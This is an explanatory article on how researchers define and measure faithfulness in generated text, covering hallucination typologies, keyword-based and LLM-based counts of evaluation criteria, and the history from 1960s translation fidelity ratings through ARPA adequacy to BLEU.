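# Faithfulness in Generated Text: Why Researchers Now Measure It So Often, and How Well They Can

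## What does it mean for generated text to be faithful?

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by computer, such as a summary of a news article, a translation, a reply in a dialogue, or a description of a table. The source is the material that a system receives and has to stay true to. For a summary, the source is the article; for a translation, it is the original sentence; and for a description of data, it may contain no prose. A generated text is faithful when its source supports everything in it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database entry that lists the Pickwick Hotel as moderately priced. If a system turns this entry into a sentence about a hotel with high prices, the sentence is unfaithful, even if it reads well.

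Faithfulness, like fluency and relevance, is a criterion for judging text. In a human evaluation, people called annotators read the output and label or rate it. An automatic metric is a program that scores the output without a human judge. ROUGE, a long-established metric for summaries, counts the words and phrases that the output shares with a reference text, an example output that a human wrote for the same source. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess text. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) use three such judges to decide whether an answer is based entirely on a document in the prompt.

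### Faithful and true

Unlike faithfulness, factuality depends on whether a text is true of the world, whether or not the source contains the information. Suppose an article correctly reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2019 is both faithful and factual, while one that gives it as 2021, an error that Ji and colleagues use as an illustration, is neither. A summary can also have one property without the other, which is easiest to see when the source is wrong. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine a passage with the claim that water has a smell. A summary that repeats the claim is faithful but false. A summary that replaces it with "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful, and Bao and colleagues count it as a hallucination.

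The case for penalising a system that corrects a mistake in its source is that judging the source and judging the text are separate tasks. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) bases its definition on that separation. Given a statement s and a passage P, the test is whether an ordinary reader would affirm, with some chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s". The test does not depend on whether P is right, and the paper leaves the quality of the source to other measures.

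A passage can support a statement in this sense without repeating it. One of their passages gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and dates his first solo album to November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes the test, although the passage never gives his age. If the system wrote only "he was 25 years old", the annotator first works out what those words convey in context and then tests the fuller statement.

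Other inferences are less secure. Rashkin and colleagues list as a hard case a passage that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, with an output that gives 558 minutes for the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader has to know already that these three films make up the trilogy. A commenter on NLG researcher Ehud Reiter's blog post *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025) offers a medical example. A record of type 1 diabetes, but not type 2, supports the statement that a patient depends on insulin, and an annotator without medical knowledge could easily misjudge both cases.

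Text can also mislead when each sentence is accurate on its own. Reiter borrows an example from basketball reporting, in which Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and, in the next sentence, Isaiah Thomas added 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would call any statement a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something untrue, even if it is literally true. Interpreting each sentence in context, as Rashkin and colleagues require, might catch this case, but only if the annotator notices that "added" implies the two players were teammates.

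Researchers use "faithful" and related terms loosely. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of automatic metrics, treats "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" as interchangeable. The FACTS Grounding benchmark reports a "factuality score" that measures only whether the supplied document supports the text. In *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), faithfulness means agreement with the input for summaries and translations, where the input holds all the information the output needs, but agreement with world knowledge for open-ended tasks such as writing a news story from scratch. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, also counts an output of the wrong length or tone as unfaithful. Interpreting a faithfulness score therefore requires knowing what the study compared the text with.

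### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

A hallucination is generated content that lacks support. Bao and colleagues note that some authors mean support from facts about the world, while others mean support from the input. Faithfulness concerns only the input. Researchers usually divide hallucinations into two kinds, following Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), whose paper *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles.

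One of those articles reported that the Conservative MP Zac Goldsmith had won his party's primary for the London mayoral election. It named Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan, London and the office of mayor all appear in the article, but the system combined them into a claim that the article does not support. This is an intrinsic hallucination, which is content that misrepresents information in the source. Another system wrote of "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The article mentions UKIP but not the name Nigel, so the first name is an extrinsic hallucination, which is content that a reader cannot infer from the source.

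Whether a hallucination counts as intrinsic or extrinsic depends on the definitions used. Ji and colleagues define intrinsic hallucination more narrowly than Maynez and colleagues do, as output that contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Maynez and colleagues object to "former London mayor" only because the article does not confirm it. Unless something else in the article rules the claim out, the phrase is intrinsic by their older definition and extrinsic by the newer one.

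Later work has changed the terms further. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) defines extrinsic hallucination as content that isn't grounded in the model's training data, so the term no longer refers to the source document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) attributes such changes to the move from specific tasks to open-ended generation, where there is often no source to check. It also notes that the definition a benchmark adopts directly affects what it measures.

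### Three choices in every definition

In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, a survey of human evaluations of hallucination, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) find that definitions differ in what the annotator checks the text against, whether unverifiable content counts as an error or only contradiction does, and how finely errors are sorted. Each of these choices can change how a sentence is labelled. For example, the BBC article supports everything in the summary "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election" except the year, which it never gives.

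An annotator who checks the sentence against the article marks "2016" as a hallucination, but one who checks it against world knowledge finds no error, since the election did take place in 2016. Some definitions require only that the text agree with itself, and the sentence meets that standard too. Checking for self-consistency can expose errors without any source. Reiter cites a medical summary that reported both "no family history of bowel issues" and a father with colon cancer, one of which must be wrong. Annotators also need to define what counts as the article. It says the current mayor will step down "next year", so a reader could work out the year if the publication date were part of the source.

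Suppose the annotator uses only the text of the article, not its date. If only contradiction counts as an error, the sentence passes, because nothing in the article conflicts with 2016. If unverifiable content counts too, it fails. Benchmarks differ in how strict they are on this point. In *DR³-Eval* (2026), a test of AI systems that write research reports, a statement passes if it is "relevant and not contradictory" to the source document. The judge is told to be lenient and to accept a statement on any one of seven grounds, including that the document partly supports it or that it is a reasonable interpretation. The Goldsmith sentence would pass easily. In FACTS Grounding, a single informative claim without support in the prompt makes the whole response "not accurate". Honovich and colleagues are also strict. When a dataset labels statements that the evidence refutes separately from those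 it leaves open, they count both as inconsistent.

A finer scheme lets the annotator record more about each error. With two labels, the Goldsmith sentence is marked as hallucinated, and so is one about Nigel Goldsmith of UKIP. Maynez and colleagues' scheme labels the year extrinsic. Li and colleagues split extrinsic errors into factual and non-factual, which separates "2016" from "Nigel", and they divide intrinsic errors by the part of the statement that is wrong, such as the verb, the entity or the time and place. *HAD* distinguishes 11 categories.

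Other schemes grade errors by the harm they do. One definition that Schmidtová and colleagues collected calls an error major if a newspaper would have to print a correction to keep its reputation. Reiter argues that a yes-or-no label is too crude for real use. For example, wrongly recording that a patient was vomiting could change the patient's treatment, but wrongly recording that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not. So a system that hallucinates more may still be better if fewer of its hallucinations do harm.

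These choices can change how models rank. Bao and colleagues had annotators label summaries from ten models, using only source passages on which automatic detectors often disagreed. They call a hallucination "benign" if world knowledge or common sense supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it, "questionable" if people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination, and "unwanted" otherwise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, ranks fourth when only unwanted hallucinations count, with 49% of its summaries containing at least one, but ties for seventh when all three kinds count, with 84%. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo swap first and second place.

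### The dispute over true additions

Researchers disagree about whether an addition like "2016" is a fault. Maynez and colleagues argue that people who write summaries naturally draw on what they know, and that this often helps readers, as when a sports report shows an understanding of the game or a summary reflects what its particular audience needs. The human-written reference summary of the London article also contained the year. Maynez and colleagues would accept a hallucination if it improves the summary and is true given the document and the relevant background knowledge. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) take a similar view in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They built a detector that separates true from false additions of entities, such as names, and used it as a training signal to make summaries more factual.

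The strength of this argument depends partly on how often additions are true, and the figures seem to conflict. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, while Li and colleagues, reviewing the summarisation research, reported that more than half of hallucinated entities are true. Some of the gap probably arises because Maynez and colleagues' annotators judged each summary as a whole, so a correct "2016" got no credit in a sentence that also included an invented Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin.

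Honovich and colleagues reject the distinction that Maynez and colleagues draw between true and false additions. They argue that what counts as true of the "real world" depends on the knowledge, values and beliefs of whoever is judging, whereas a test confined to the source is better defined. Ji and colleagues report a more practical worry in the literature, that readers cannot verify added material from the source, which raises the risk of factual error. They also observe that tolerance for additions is very low in summaries and descriptions of data, and higher in open-ended dialogue, where a system also has to be engaging. Every prompt in FACTS Grounding tells the model to use only the supplied document, so even a true addition breaks the instructions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the same prompts for the benchmark's second version.

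Bao and colleagues use the label "benign" as a compromise, for content that the source does not support but that they do not treat as harmful. But annotators have to guess what a reader would welcome, and they agree poorly on when the label applies.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since both would mark "2016" as unsupported. Maynez and colleagues call it a factual hallucination rather than faithful, and they collected judgements of support and truth in separate rounds, with Wikipedia and Google Search available in the second. The camps differ over whether to count the year against the summariser, and the answer surely depends on the use. A doctor reading a summary of a consultation needs every item in it to come from the consultation, while a newspaper reader loses nothing by learning the year of an election. For measurement, though, the strict definition is better, because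 a study can always add a score for truth to a score for support, but nobody can separate the two once they are combined in a single score that doesn't penalise true additions.

### The other meaning of "faithful"

Research on explaining AI models uses "faithful" in a different sense. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation of a model faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They insist on separating this from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation seems to people. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) applies the idea to the reasoning steps a language model writes before answering. To be faithful, those steps must identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how the factors together led to the output.

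Some tests of faithfulness don't use a source document. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) checks explanations of models that play a survival game. If the explanation is that a model made a stone pickaxe because it prioritized gathering iron, the method can remove the iron from the game state and run the model again. If the model still makes the pickaxe, the claim fails.

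An explanation can be faithful to the source text but not to the system that produced it. Suppose a summariser drops a paragraph because it came last, but justifies the omission by pointing to a sentence in the article. The article supports the justification, but the justification doesn't give the system's actual reason. Authors in both fields usually write just "faithfulness", so a count of papers that use the word will mix the two meanings unless someone separates them.

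## Is faithfulness really the fastest-growing criterion?

Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched seven decades of computational linguistics papers for the names of criteria. They call faithfulness the fastest-rising criterion since 2020. Among papers with human evaluation, the share that mention it rose from 1.7% in 2015 to 29.8% in 2025. The rise is hard to dispute, although the share of papers in which people rated something called faithfulness is probably lower than 29.8%. The ranking is less certain because the paper gives a growth rate only for faithfulness.

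### How the study counted papers

The papers date from 1952 to 2025 and come from the ACL Anthology, the field's main online archive. The researchers filtered them with regular expressions, search patterns that match a word in its various forms. They began with 85,792 papers, removed 3,839 "meta-papers", and kept those that matched one of 13 generation tasks, such as translation, summarisation or dialogue. That left 20,593. Requiring some sign of an evaluation reduced the total to 16,587. A final search of the full texts for tasks raised it to 24,291, so nearly a third of the corpus depends on that last step, even though a task name can easily turn up in a paper about something else.

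Of the 24,291 papers, 8,894 (37%) matched a pattern for human evaluation. The patterns include "human eval", "annotators", "crowdsourc", "Likert" (a type of rating scale) and the name of Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk. Some of these are too broad. For example, a paper could match on "annotators" because its team hired them to build a training set, even if nobody judged a system's output.

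The researchers then searched the 8,894 papers for criterion names. They took the names from *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020), which found more than 200 terms for aspects of quality in 165 papers. One paper can mention several criteria, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek used keywords after first trying to prompt a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to extract a structured record of each evaluation. Compared with expert annotations, the model missed too many details, such as how many annotators took part. The keyword method also missed about one in six of the cases it should have found in a check on 51 papers (82.4% recall). Recall does not measure false matches, which are the bigger concern for faithfulness.

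### What the growth rate means

To estimate the speed of the rise, the researchers fitted a logistic regression. This is a standard way to model a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a paper mentions faithfulness, as it changes with another variable, here the year. If p is the probability that a paper from year t mentions the criterion, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds. A share of 1.7% means odds of about 0.017, or one paper with the word for every 58 without it. A share of 29.8% means odds of about 0.42, or one for every 2.4. Working with odds keeps the model's predictions between 0% and 100%, whereas a straight line through the percentages could go outside that range.

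The coefficient b for faithfulness is 0.3329, so the logarithm of the odds rises by 0.3329 each year. This multiplies the odds by e^0.3329, or about 1.40, each year, which doubles them roughly every two years.

The published shares for 2015 and 2025, 1.7% and 29.8%, agree well with the fitted rate, given that the regression uses every year and this comparison uses only two. Between those years the odds grew about 24.5-fold, or by a factor of 1.38 a year. At the fitted rate, they would have grown 28-fold, raising the share to about 33%. The regression is also more reliable than the comparison because the 2015 share is based on few papers. Even if 500 papers from 2015 had used human evaluation, 1.7% would be only eight or nine of them.

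With a single coefficient, the estimated odds grow by the same factor every year. The researchers date the revival of faithfulness to 2020, so 1.40 probably overstates the growth before then and understates it since.

### Fastest-growing, and among what?

A logistic coefficient measures proportional growth in the odds, which favours criteria that start out rare. A criterion that went from 0.1% of papers to 2.4% over the decade would have the same 24.5-fold rise in odds as faithfulness, though few readers would notice the change. One that went from 20% to 40% would have added far more papers, but its odds would have grown by only about 10% a year. Faithfulness also gained 28 percentage points, so it grew a lot in absolute terms too.

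Showing that faithfulness grew fastest requires comparing its coefficient with those of the other criteria. The paper reports that fluency and grammaticality are declining, which rules them out, but it gives no coefficient for relevance, coherence, accuracy or the rest. The researchers have published their code and search patterns, so anyone could settle the question by running the same regression on the other criterion names.

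Even without that table, we can rule out the most familiar candidates by arithmetic. A criterion that appeared in 10% of papers in 2015 would have to reach about 76% by 2025 to match the coefficient for faithfulness. Relevance, which averages 21.6% over all years, almost certainly didn't grow that much. Recent years have far more papers than early ones, so such growth would have pulled the average much higher. Only a criterion that was rare in 2015 could have matched faithfulness, and it would probably still be uncommon today.

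Another limit is that the list of names dates from 2020, so a criterion that became common with chatbots, such as harmlessness, could have grown faster without being counted. This seems unlikely to change the ranking. Even in dialogue research, where safety criteria are most to be expected, later work found that researchers ask LLM judges to rate them but rarely ask human annotators.

None of this shows that faithfulness is the most common criterion. The paper's figures for fluency (22.5%) and relevance (21.6%) can't be compared directly with the 29.8% for faithfulness, because they are averages over the whole period, including decades when few researchers ran human evaluations, while the 29.8% is for a single year. If fluency has been declining, faithfulness may well have passed it by 2025, but we would need the 2025 figure for fluency to show that.

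### What a keyword match can hide

A paper can contain the word "faithfulness" even if its annotators never rated faithfulness. The word may appear in a summary of earlier research, or as the name of an automatic score in a paper whose annotators rated only fluency. It may also have its other meaning, that an explanation accurately reflects a model's reasoning. The filter for generation tasks removes much of the research on explanations, but question answering is one of the 13 tasks, so a study of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answers could pass.

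False matches distort the growth trend only if their share of all matches rises over time. If the same proportion were false every year, faithfulness would look too common throughout, but its growth would look much the same. The share probably did rise, because research on hallucination was expanding rapidly, and even a paper that mentions the subject only in passing is likely to use the word "faithful".

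Before choosing which studies to read for their 2025 survey of human evaluations of hallucination, Schmidtová and colleagues ran an automatic search over 12,418 papers published between 2019 and 2024 at seven conferences and in two journals. The search found 1,405 papers that mention hallucination (or "confabulation", a less common synonym), 3,552 that mention human evaluation or manual analysis, and 731 that mention both. The overlap as a share of the first group moves in the opposite direction to its share of the second. The last column below is calculated from the survey's yearly counts.

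| Year | Papers that mention hallucination | Of these, also mention human evaluation | Papers that mention human evaluation | Of these, also mention hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 36 | 23 (64%) | 446 | 5% |
| 2020 | 57 | 40 (70%) | 442 | 9% |
| 2021 | 79 | 53 (67%) | 450 | 12% |
| 2022 | 136 | 91 (67%) | 482 | 19% |
| 2023 | 349 | 198 (57%) | 774 | 26% |
| 2024 | 748 | 326 (44%) | 958 | 34% |

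By 2024, most hallucination papers no longer mentioned human evaluation. The number that did still grew from 40 in 2020 to 326 in 2024, but the total number of hallucination papers grew faster. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that the effort human evaluation takes and the availability of cheaper LLM judges both contributed. The 2026 study counts only papers with human evaluation, so it leaves out the growing body of work that tests for hallucination in other ways.

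Among papers that mention human evaluation, the share that also mention hallucination rose from 5% to 34% in five years, an even steeper rise than the one for faithfulness. The subject became much more prominent in this part of the literature, which supports the 2026 finding. The support is not fully independent, because Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek worked on both studies and both rely on keywords. The counts would also include a paper that mentions hallucination only in its introduction.

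The survey also shows how far a keyword search can overstate actual practice. It ranked the 731 papers by how often the search terms occurred, giving priority to those with a term in the abstract, and then checked the top 150 by hand. Only 67 of these top matches, fewer than half, qualified as human evaluations of hallucination in text. Some of the others probably failed only because they also dealt with images, which the survey excluded.

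If the matches for faithfulness in 2025 were no better than that, while every match in 2015 was genuine, the 2025 share would fall from 29.8% to about 13%. The odds would then have grown about ninefold over the decade, or by a factor of 1.24 a year. This assumption is deliberately harsh, and the screening concerned a different word, so the result is only a rough guide. It suggests that false matches could account for much of the growth rate, but that the share would still have risen substantially.

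A search for "faithfulness" can also undercount, because it misses papers in which annotators check a summary against its article under the heading "factual consistency", "groundedness" or "accuracy". If researchers have come to prefer the word "faithfulness" for something they already measured under another name, the count will rise with no change in what annotators do. Translation is the obvious place to look for this, since its researchers have long rated adequacy, roughly how well a translation conveys the meaning of the original. In the 2026 study, 27% of human-evaluation papers on translation mention adequacy, averaged over all years, and 14% mention faithfulness.

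### Changes in the mix of papers

A criterion's share can also rise because the corpus changes. The 2026 study covers fewer venues after 2022 than before, though it includes the most important NLG venues throughout. The researchers warn that this may slightly inflate recent rates of human evaluation. If faithfulness was always more popular at the major venues, dropping smaller ones would raise its share even if researchers at each venue kept evaluating text the same way.

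This can explain only part of the rise. The 2025 survey drew on the same list of conferences and journals every year, and the share of its human-evaluation papers that mention hallucination had almost quadrupled by 2022, before the 2026 study's coverage narrowed.

The paper's breakdown by task suggests that little of the increase came from researchers moving to tasks where faithfulness is judged more often. Translation makes up more than half of the 2026 corpus, but averaged over all years, faithfulness appears in 14% of the human-evaluation papers on translation, the same share as for summarisation and text simplification. The share is 13% for generating text from data and 6% for dialogue, and none of the ten most common tasks exceeds 14%. If each task had kept a constant rate, no change in the mix of these tasks could have produced 29.8%. The breakdown includes only single-task papers,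 but among those the rate must have risen within tasks.

### A count without keywords

In *Order in the Evaluation Court*, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead had three language models read the full text of 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Each model answered four yes-or-no questions, including whether the paper dealt with text generation and whether people had evaluated the output, and listed the criteria the human evaluators used. The researchers took the majority answer and had a fourth model check the results against the paper. They then dropped tasks whose output is not natural language, such as code generation, and kept the 30 most common remaining tasks. That left 3,334 papers, of which 1,711 report human evaluation.

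A model that looks for what annotators rated should be less easily misled by a passing mention in the related work. To test the method, 11 researchers labelled 110 papers by hand. The models' final answers on whether a paper included human evaluation matched the human labels 90% of the time, almost as often as two rounds of human labelling matched each other (92%). In a separate check on 60 papers, the extracted lists of human-evaluation criteria scored an average of 2.79, where 3 is a full match with the human annotators.

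Faithfulness is less prominent in the resulting counts than in the keyword study. The plain label "faithfulness" appears 143 times among the human-evaluation criteria, against 746 for "fluency", a ratio of about one to five. In the keyword study, the two words are equally common in summarisation papers, at 14% each, and the ratio in translation papers is 14 to 24. The keyword figures also include the years before 2020, when faithfulness was rarer, so the gap should have been narrower in the newer papers. The label counts leave out longer phrasings, and the two corpora differ in other ways. Still, the most likely explanation is that many of the keyword matches for faithfulness come from papers that discuss it without asking annotators to rate it.

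The trends are harder to compare because Yang and colleagues sort criterion names into a standard taxonomy and do not track faithfulness as its own category. In summarisation, "Factual Truth" and "Absence of Omissions" gain while fluency declines. The decline of fluency fits the 2026 keyword study. The growth of "Factual Truth" may not mean that researchers now care more about whether a summary is true than whether it is faithful.

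Faithfulness may not be the fastest-growing criterion, because the criteria were sorted by name, without their definitions. "Faithfulness" and "meaning preservation" went into "Consistency with Input", while "factual consistency" went into "Factual Truth". But in research on summaries, factual consistency usually means agreement with the article being summarized, so some of the growth in "Factual Truth" could be growth in faithfulness. The reverse error is also possible, since some authors use "faithful" to mean agreement with world knowledge.

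In an earlier version of the same paper, Yang and colleagues merged criteria mainly by spelling, so that "Language Fluency" became "Fluency". They reported that in summarisation faithfulness was gaining importance while factuality declined. In the later version, a factual category rises. In the overall tallies, "Factuality" covered 262 papers in the earlier version, and "Factual Truth" covers 778 in the later one. Both versions surveyed the same papers, so the broader grouping probably turned the decline into a gain.

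The earlier version also used an unusual measure of importance, ranking each criterion in its charts by a likelihood ratio. This is the share of papers on one task that use the criterion divided by the share of all other papers that use it. Suppose 30% of summarisation papers assess faithfulness and 10% of other papers do, a ratio of 3. If the shares later rise to 40% and 20%, the ratio falls to 2, even though assessing faithfulness has become more common in both groups. A rising rank in summarisation therefore means that faithfulness became more characteristic of that task than of others. The keyword study simply measures how many papers mention the word, so its results need not follow the same trend.

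In the later version, "Consistency with Input", the category that includes faithfulness, ranks seventh among human-evaluation criteria by number of papers, with 476. Fluency ranks first and relevance to the input second, with 805. These totals cover 2020 to 2025, so they do not show where faithfulness ranked in the final year, but they do show that it was far less common than the leading criteria when its rapid growth began.

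The totals also depend on how well a taxonomy groups the different names papers use for their criteria. Yang and colleagues count 4,953 distinct names for human-evaluation criteria in their corpus, while Howcroft and colleagues found a little over 200 in a much smaller one. A search for one name will miss papers that assess the same quality under another, and a category built from names alone will combine papers that assess different qualities.

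## Why did faithfulness fall out of use and then return?

In their 2026 trend study, Schmidtová and colleagues describe a U-shaped curve in the use of faithfulness as a criterion. Researchers judged it in early work on translation and text generation, had largely stopped by the 2010s, and took it up again from 2020. The study attributes the decline to automatic metrics and the revival to research on hallucination. Both explanations are plausible but incomplete. For decades, machine-written text that read badly was usually unfaithful too, so researchers who measured one fault could roughly estimate the other. Faithfulness became worth measuring separately once machines could write well and still get the source wrong.

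### Fidelity in the 1960s

The early work on faithfulness was in machine translation. In the mid-1960s the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the US government, paid John B. Carroll of Harvard to develop a standard way of rating translations. The committee's report included a short account, *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (ALPAC, 1966), and Carroll gave a fuller one in a journal article with the same title (Carroll, 1966).

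Carroll reasoned that a good translation needs two qualities, intelligibility and fidelity to the sense of the original. He took 144 sentences from a Russian book on cybernetics, each in six English translations, three by people and three by machines. Raters first saw a translated sentence alone and scored its intelligibility from 1 to 9. They then saw the original beneath it and scored the original's "informativeness" from 0 to 9, according to how much it added to or corrected what they had understood from the translation. A high score meant low fidelity, and a 9 meant that the original completely changed or reversed the meaning.

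Eighteen of the raters were Harvard science students who knew no Russian, so they judged the translations against a careful English version by two Slavic specialists. Another 18 raters read Russian and used the Russian text. Three people from each group judged each translated sentence.

Because raters were asked about the original in this way, a translation could earn the best score by adding a plausible invention. Carroll assumed that unjustified additions would count against a translation, and he reserved 0, the best score, for translations with justifiable additions, presumably drawn from the context. But raters saw the sentences in random order, without their context, so they often could not tell a justified addition from an invented one. The same problem underlies the later dispute over whether true additions count as hallucinations.

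Averaged over each translation, the two ratings were almost perfectly inversely related. The students gave the human translations 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for intelligibility and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73, and their informativeness scores separated the six translations in the same way. The machine output helps explain the inverse relationship. One machine translation began "Any/which/some/what degree/power of the automation". Nobody could get the right meaning from that, so reading the original helped.

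A few sentences broke the pattern. One Russian sentence meant that by no means every machine may be called an automaton. The published human translation, "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton", was fluent but got the meaning wrong. The students rated it 8.33 for intelligibility and a poor 5.67 for informativeness, where lower is better. A machine translation, "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine", was clumsy but accurate, and scored 7.00 for intelligibility and a much better 2.00 for informativeness.

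Such cases were too rare to show up in the averages, which gave later researchers a reason to skip fidelity. Fidelity was also harder to rate. When the students judged the same sentence, the variance between them was 3.08 for informativeness and 1.41 for intelligibility. As long as machines wrote badly, a researcher who could collect only one rating would sensibly have chosen intelligibility.

### From fidelity to adequacy

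In the early 1990s the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department, funded three machine translation systems and needed to compare them. Its 1992 evaluation used panels of professional translators. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) describes their task as judging fidelity. ARPA dropped the panels after one round. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports that it was very hard to find enough experts in each language pair who could spare a week or more, and harder still to get them to agree. The panels also used a government scale designed for grading human translators, and the organisers had to alter its limits because of the number and kinds of errors machines made.

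The replacement was a rating called adequacy, which people without a second language could give. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) describes the 1993 procedure. Eleven native English speakers compared a system's output with an expert translation divided into fragments of roughly 5 to 20 words. For each fragment, they rated how much of its meaning appeared in the output, from 1 (absent or almost incomprehensible) to 5 (complete). They rated fluency separately, one sentence at a time. By January 1994 the evaluation had grown to 30 people, who made 13,316 adequacy judgements in total. Each person made about 769 judgements of all kinds in a single day.

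Adequacy is narrower than fidelity. Carroll's definition of fidelity covered omission, distortion and unjustified addition, but ARPA's adequacy procedure measured only omission and some distortion. The evaluator looked for each fragment of an expert translation in the system's output, so an omission lowered the score, but there was nowhere to record a sentence the system had added. A system that translated a whole article correctly and then invented a quotation from the mayor would get full marks for adequacy despite being unfaithful. A system that translated only the first half, without error, would score poorly even though its output was entirely faithful.

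The results also contained an early sign of trouble, because one system wrote better English than another but conveyed less of the French original. IBM's CANDIDE, one of the funded systems, translated French using statistics and a language model, which had learned from data to estimate how likely a string of English words is. The organisers compared it with SYSTRAN, a commercial system. In 1993 CANDIDE scored higher for fluency (0.580 against 0.540) but lower for adequacy (0.670 against 0.743). The two had differed in the same directions in 1992.

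### BLEU and the cheap comparison

Even with untrained evaluators, a human evaluation took weeks or months. *BLEU* (Papineni et al., 2002) argued that this was holding the field back, because developers changed their systems daily and needed to know at once whether a change had helped. It proposed a score that a computer could calculate at almost no cost, based on the principle that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation.

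BLEU counts the sequences of one, two, three and four words in the output that also occur in at least one reference translation. A cap stops a system from earning credit by repetition. For example, if no reference has "the" more than twice, an output that consists of "the" seven times matches on only two words of seven. If p₁ to p₄ are the matching shares for the four lengths, calculated over a whole test set, then

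BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output is longer than the references and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the references.

BLEU's formula does not include the source, and it gives every word the same weight. Suppose the reference is "The company said on Monday that profits rose by 12 percent in March". An output that replaces "rose" with "fell" still matches 12 of the 13 words and six of the ten four-word sequences, for a score of 0.76. An accurate paraphrase, "On Monday the company reported a 12 percent increase in profits for March", matches nine words and no sequence longer than two words.

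Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU could misjudge single sentences. They expected the errors to cancel out over a large test set, since they would affect every system alike. That assumption is reasonable for differences of style, but not if one system changes "rose" to "fell" more often than the others.

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on five sets of translations from Chinese, three by commercial systems and two by people. Its scores correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of ten native English speakers, who considered only readability and fluency, and at 0.96 with those of ten native Chinese speakers. High correlations are not surprising here, because each rests on just five points, with a wide gap between the people and the machines. The Chinese speakers saw no reliable difference between the two human translators, although their BLEU scores clearly differed (0.193 and 0.257). Papineni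 and colleagues suggest that this group paid more attention to adequacy, which would mean that BLEU agreed more closely with the raters who did not consider the source.

Carroll warned in 1966 that evaluation with such scores could become circular. If some form of word-counting could measure a translation's quality, he argued, developers could presumably use it to produce translations, and might then evaluate them by the same count.

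BLEU still became nearly universal. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, read 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found BLEU in 98.8% of them. 74.3% used BLEU alone, without another metric or human evaluation, and this share was 82.1% for 2019 and 2020. During the decade, researchers proposed 108 new metrics that they said were better, but 89% of these never appeared in another translation paper at the conferences in the survey. Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers used BLEU so they could compare their results with earlier ones, and also found reviewers who specifically asked for it.

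This habit could lead researchers to pick the wrong winner. In a 2020 competition for translation from Japanese, one system's BLEU score was 1.1 points higher than its nearest rival's, a margin that most papers would have treated as a clear improvement, but human evaluators preferred the rival. Researchers still rely on metrics. *Pearmut* (2026), which presents a tool for human evaluation, lists recent translation papers that have no human evaluation. It attributes this to the effort of setting one up and a trust in metrics that may be misplaced.

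Papineni and colleagues also suggested adapting BLEU to summaries, and researchers came to compare summaries with reference texts too, mostly using ROUGE. The evidence for using BLEU itself so widely was poor. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements or other measures of usefulness from 34 papers. Reiter concluded that they support using BLEU to diagnose problems in translation systems, its original purpose, but not to evaluate other kinds of generated text or to judge single texts.

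### What cheap metrics leave unexplained

BLEU explains why many papers did not use human raters, but it does not directly explain the U-shaped curve, which shows how often faithfulness appears among papers that did. If metrics had replaced a random half of all human evaluations, the share of the remaining evaluations that mention faithfulness would have stayed the same.

Faithfulness probably fell out of use partly because ARPA had replaced fidelity with adequacy nine years before BLEU. Post-editing, in which people correct a system's output and researchers measure how much work it takes, may also have contributed. Post-editors fix errors of meaning along with everything else, so the study needs no separate criterion for them. In the figures from Schmidtová and colleagues, post-editing peaked in 2014 and 2015, at 28.6% of all papers with human evaluation and 43.3% of those on translation.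 Faithfulness was close to its lowest point in those years.

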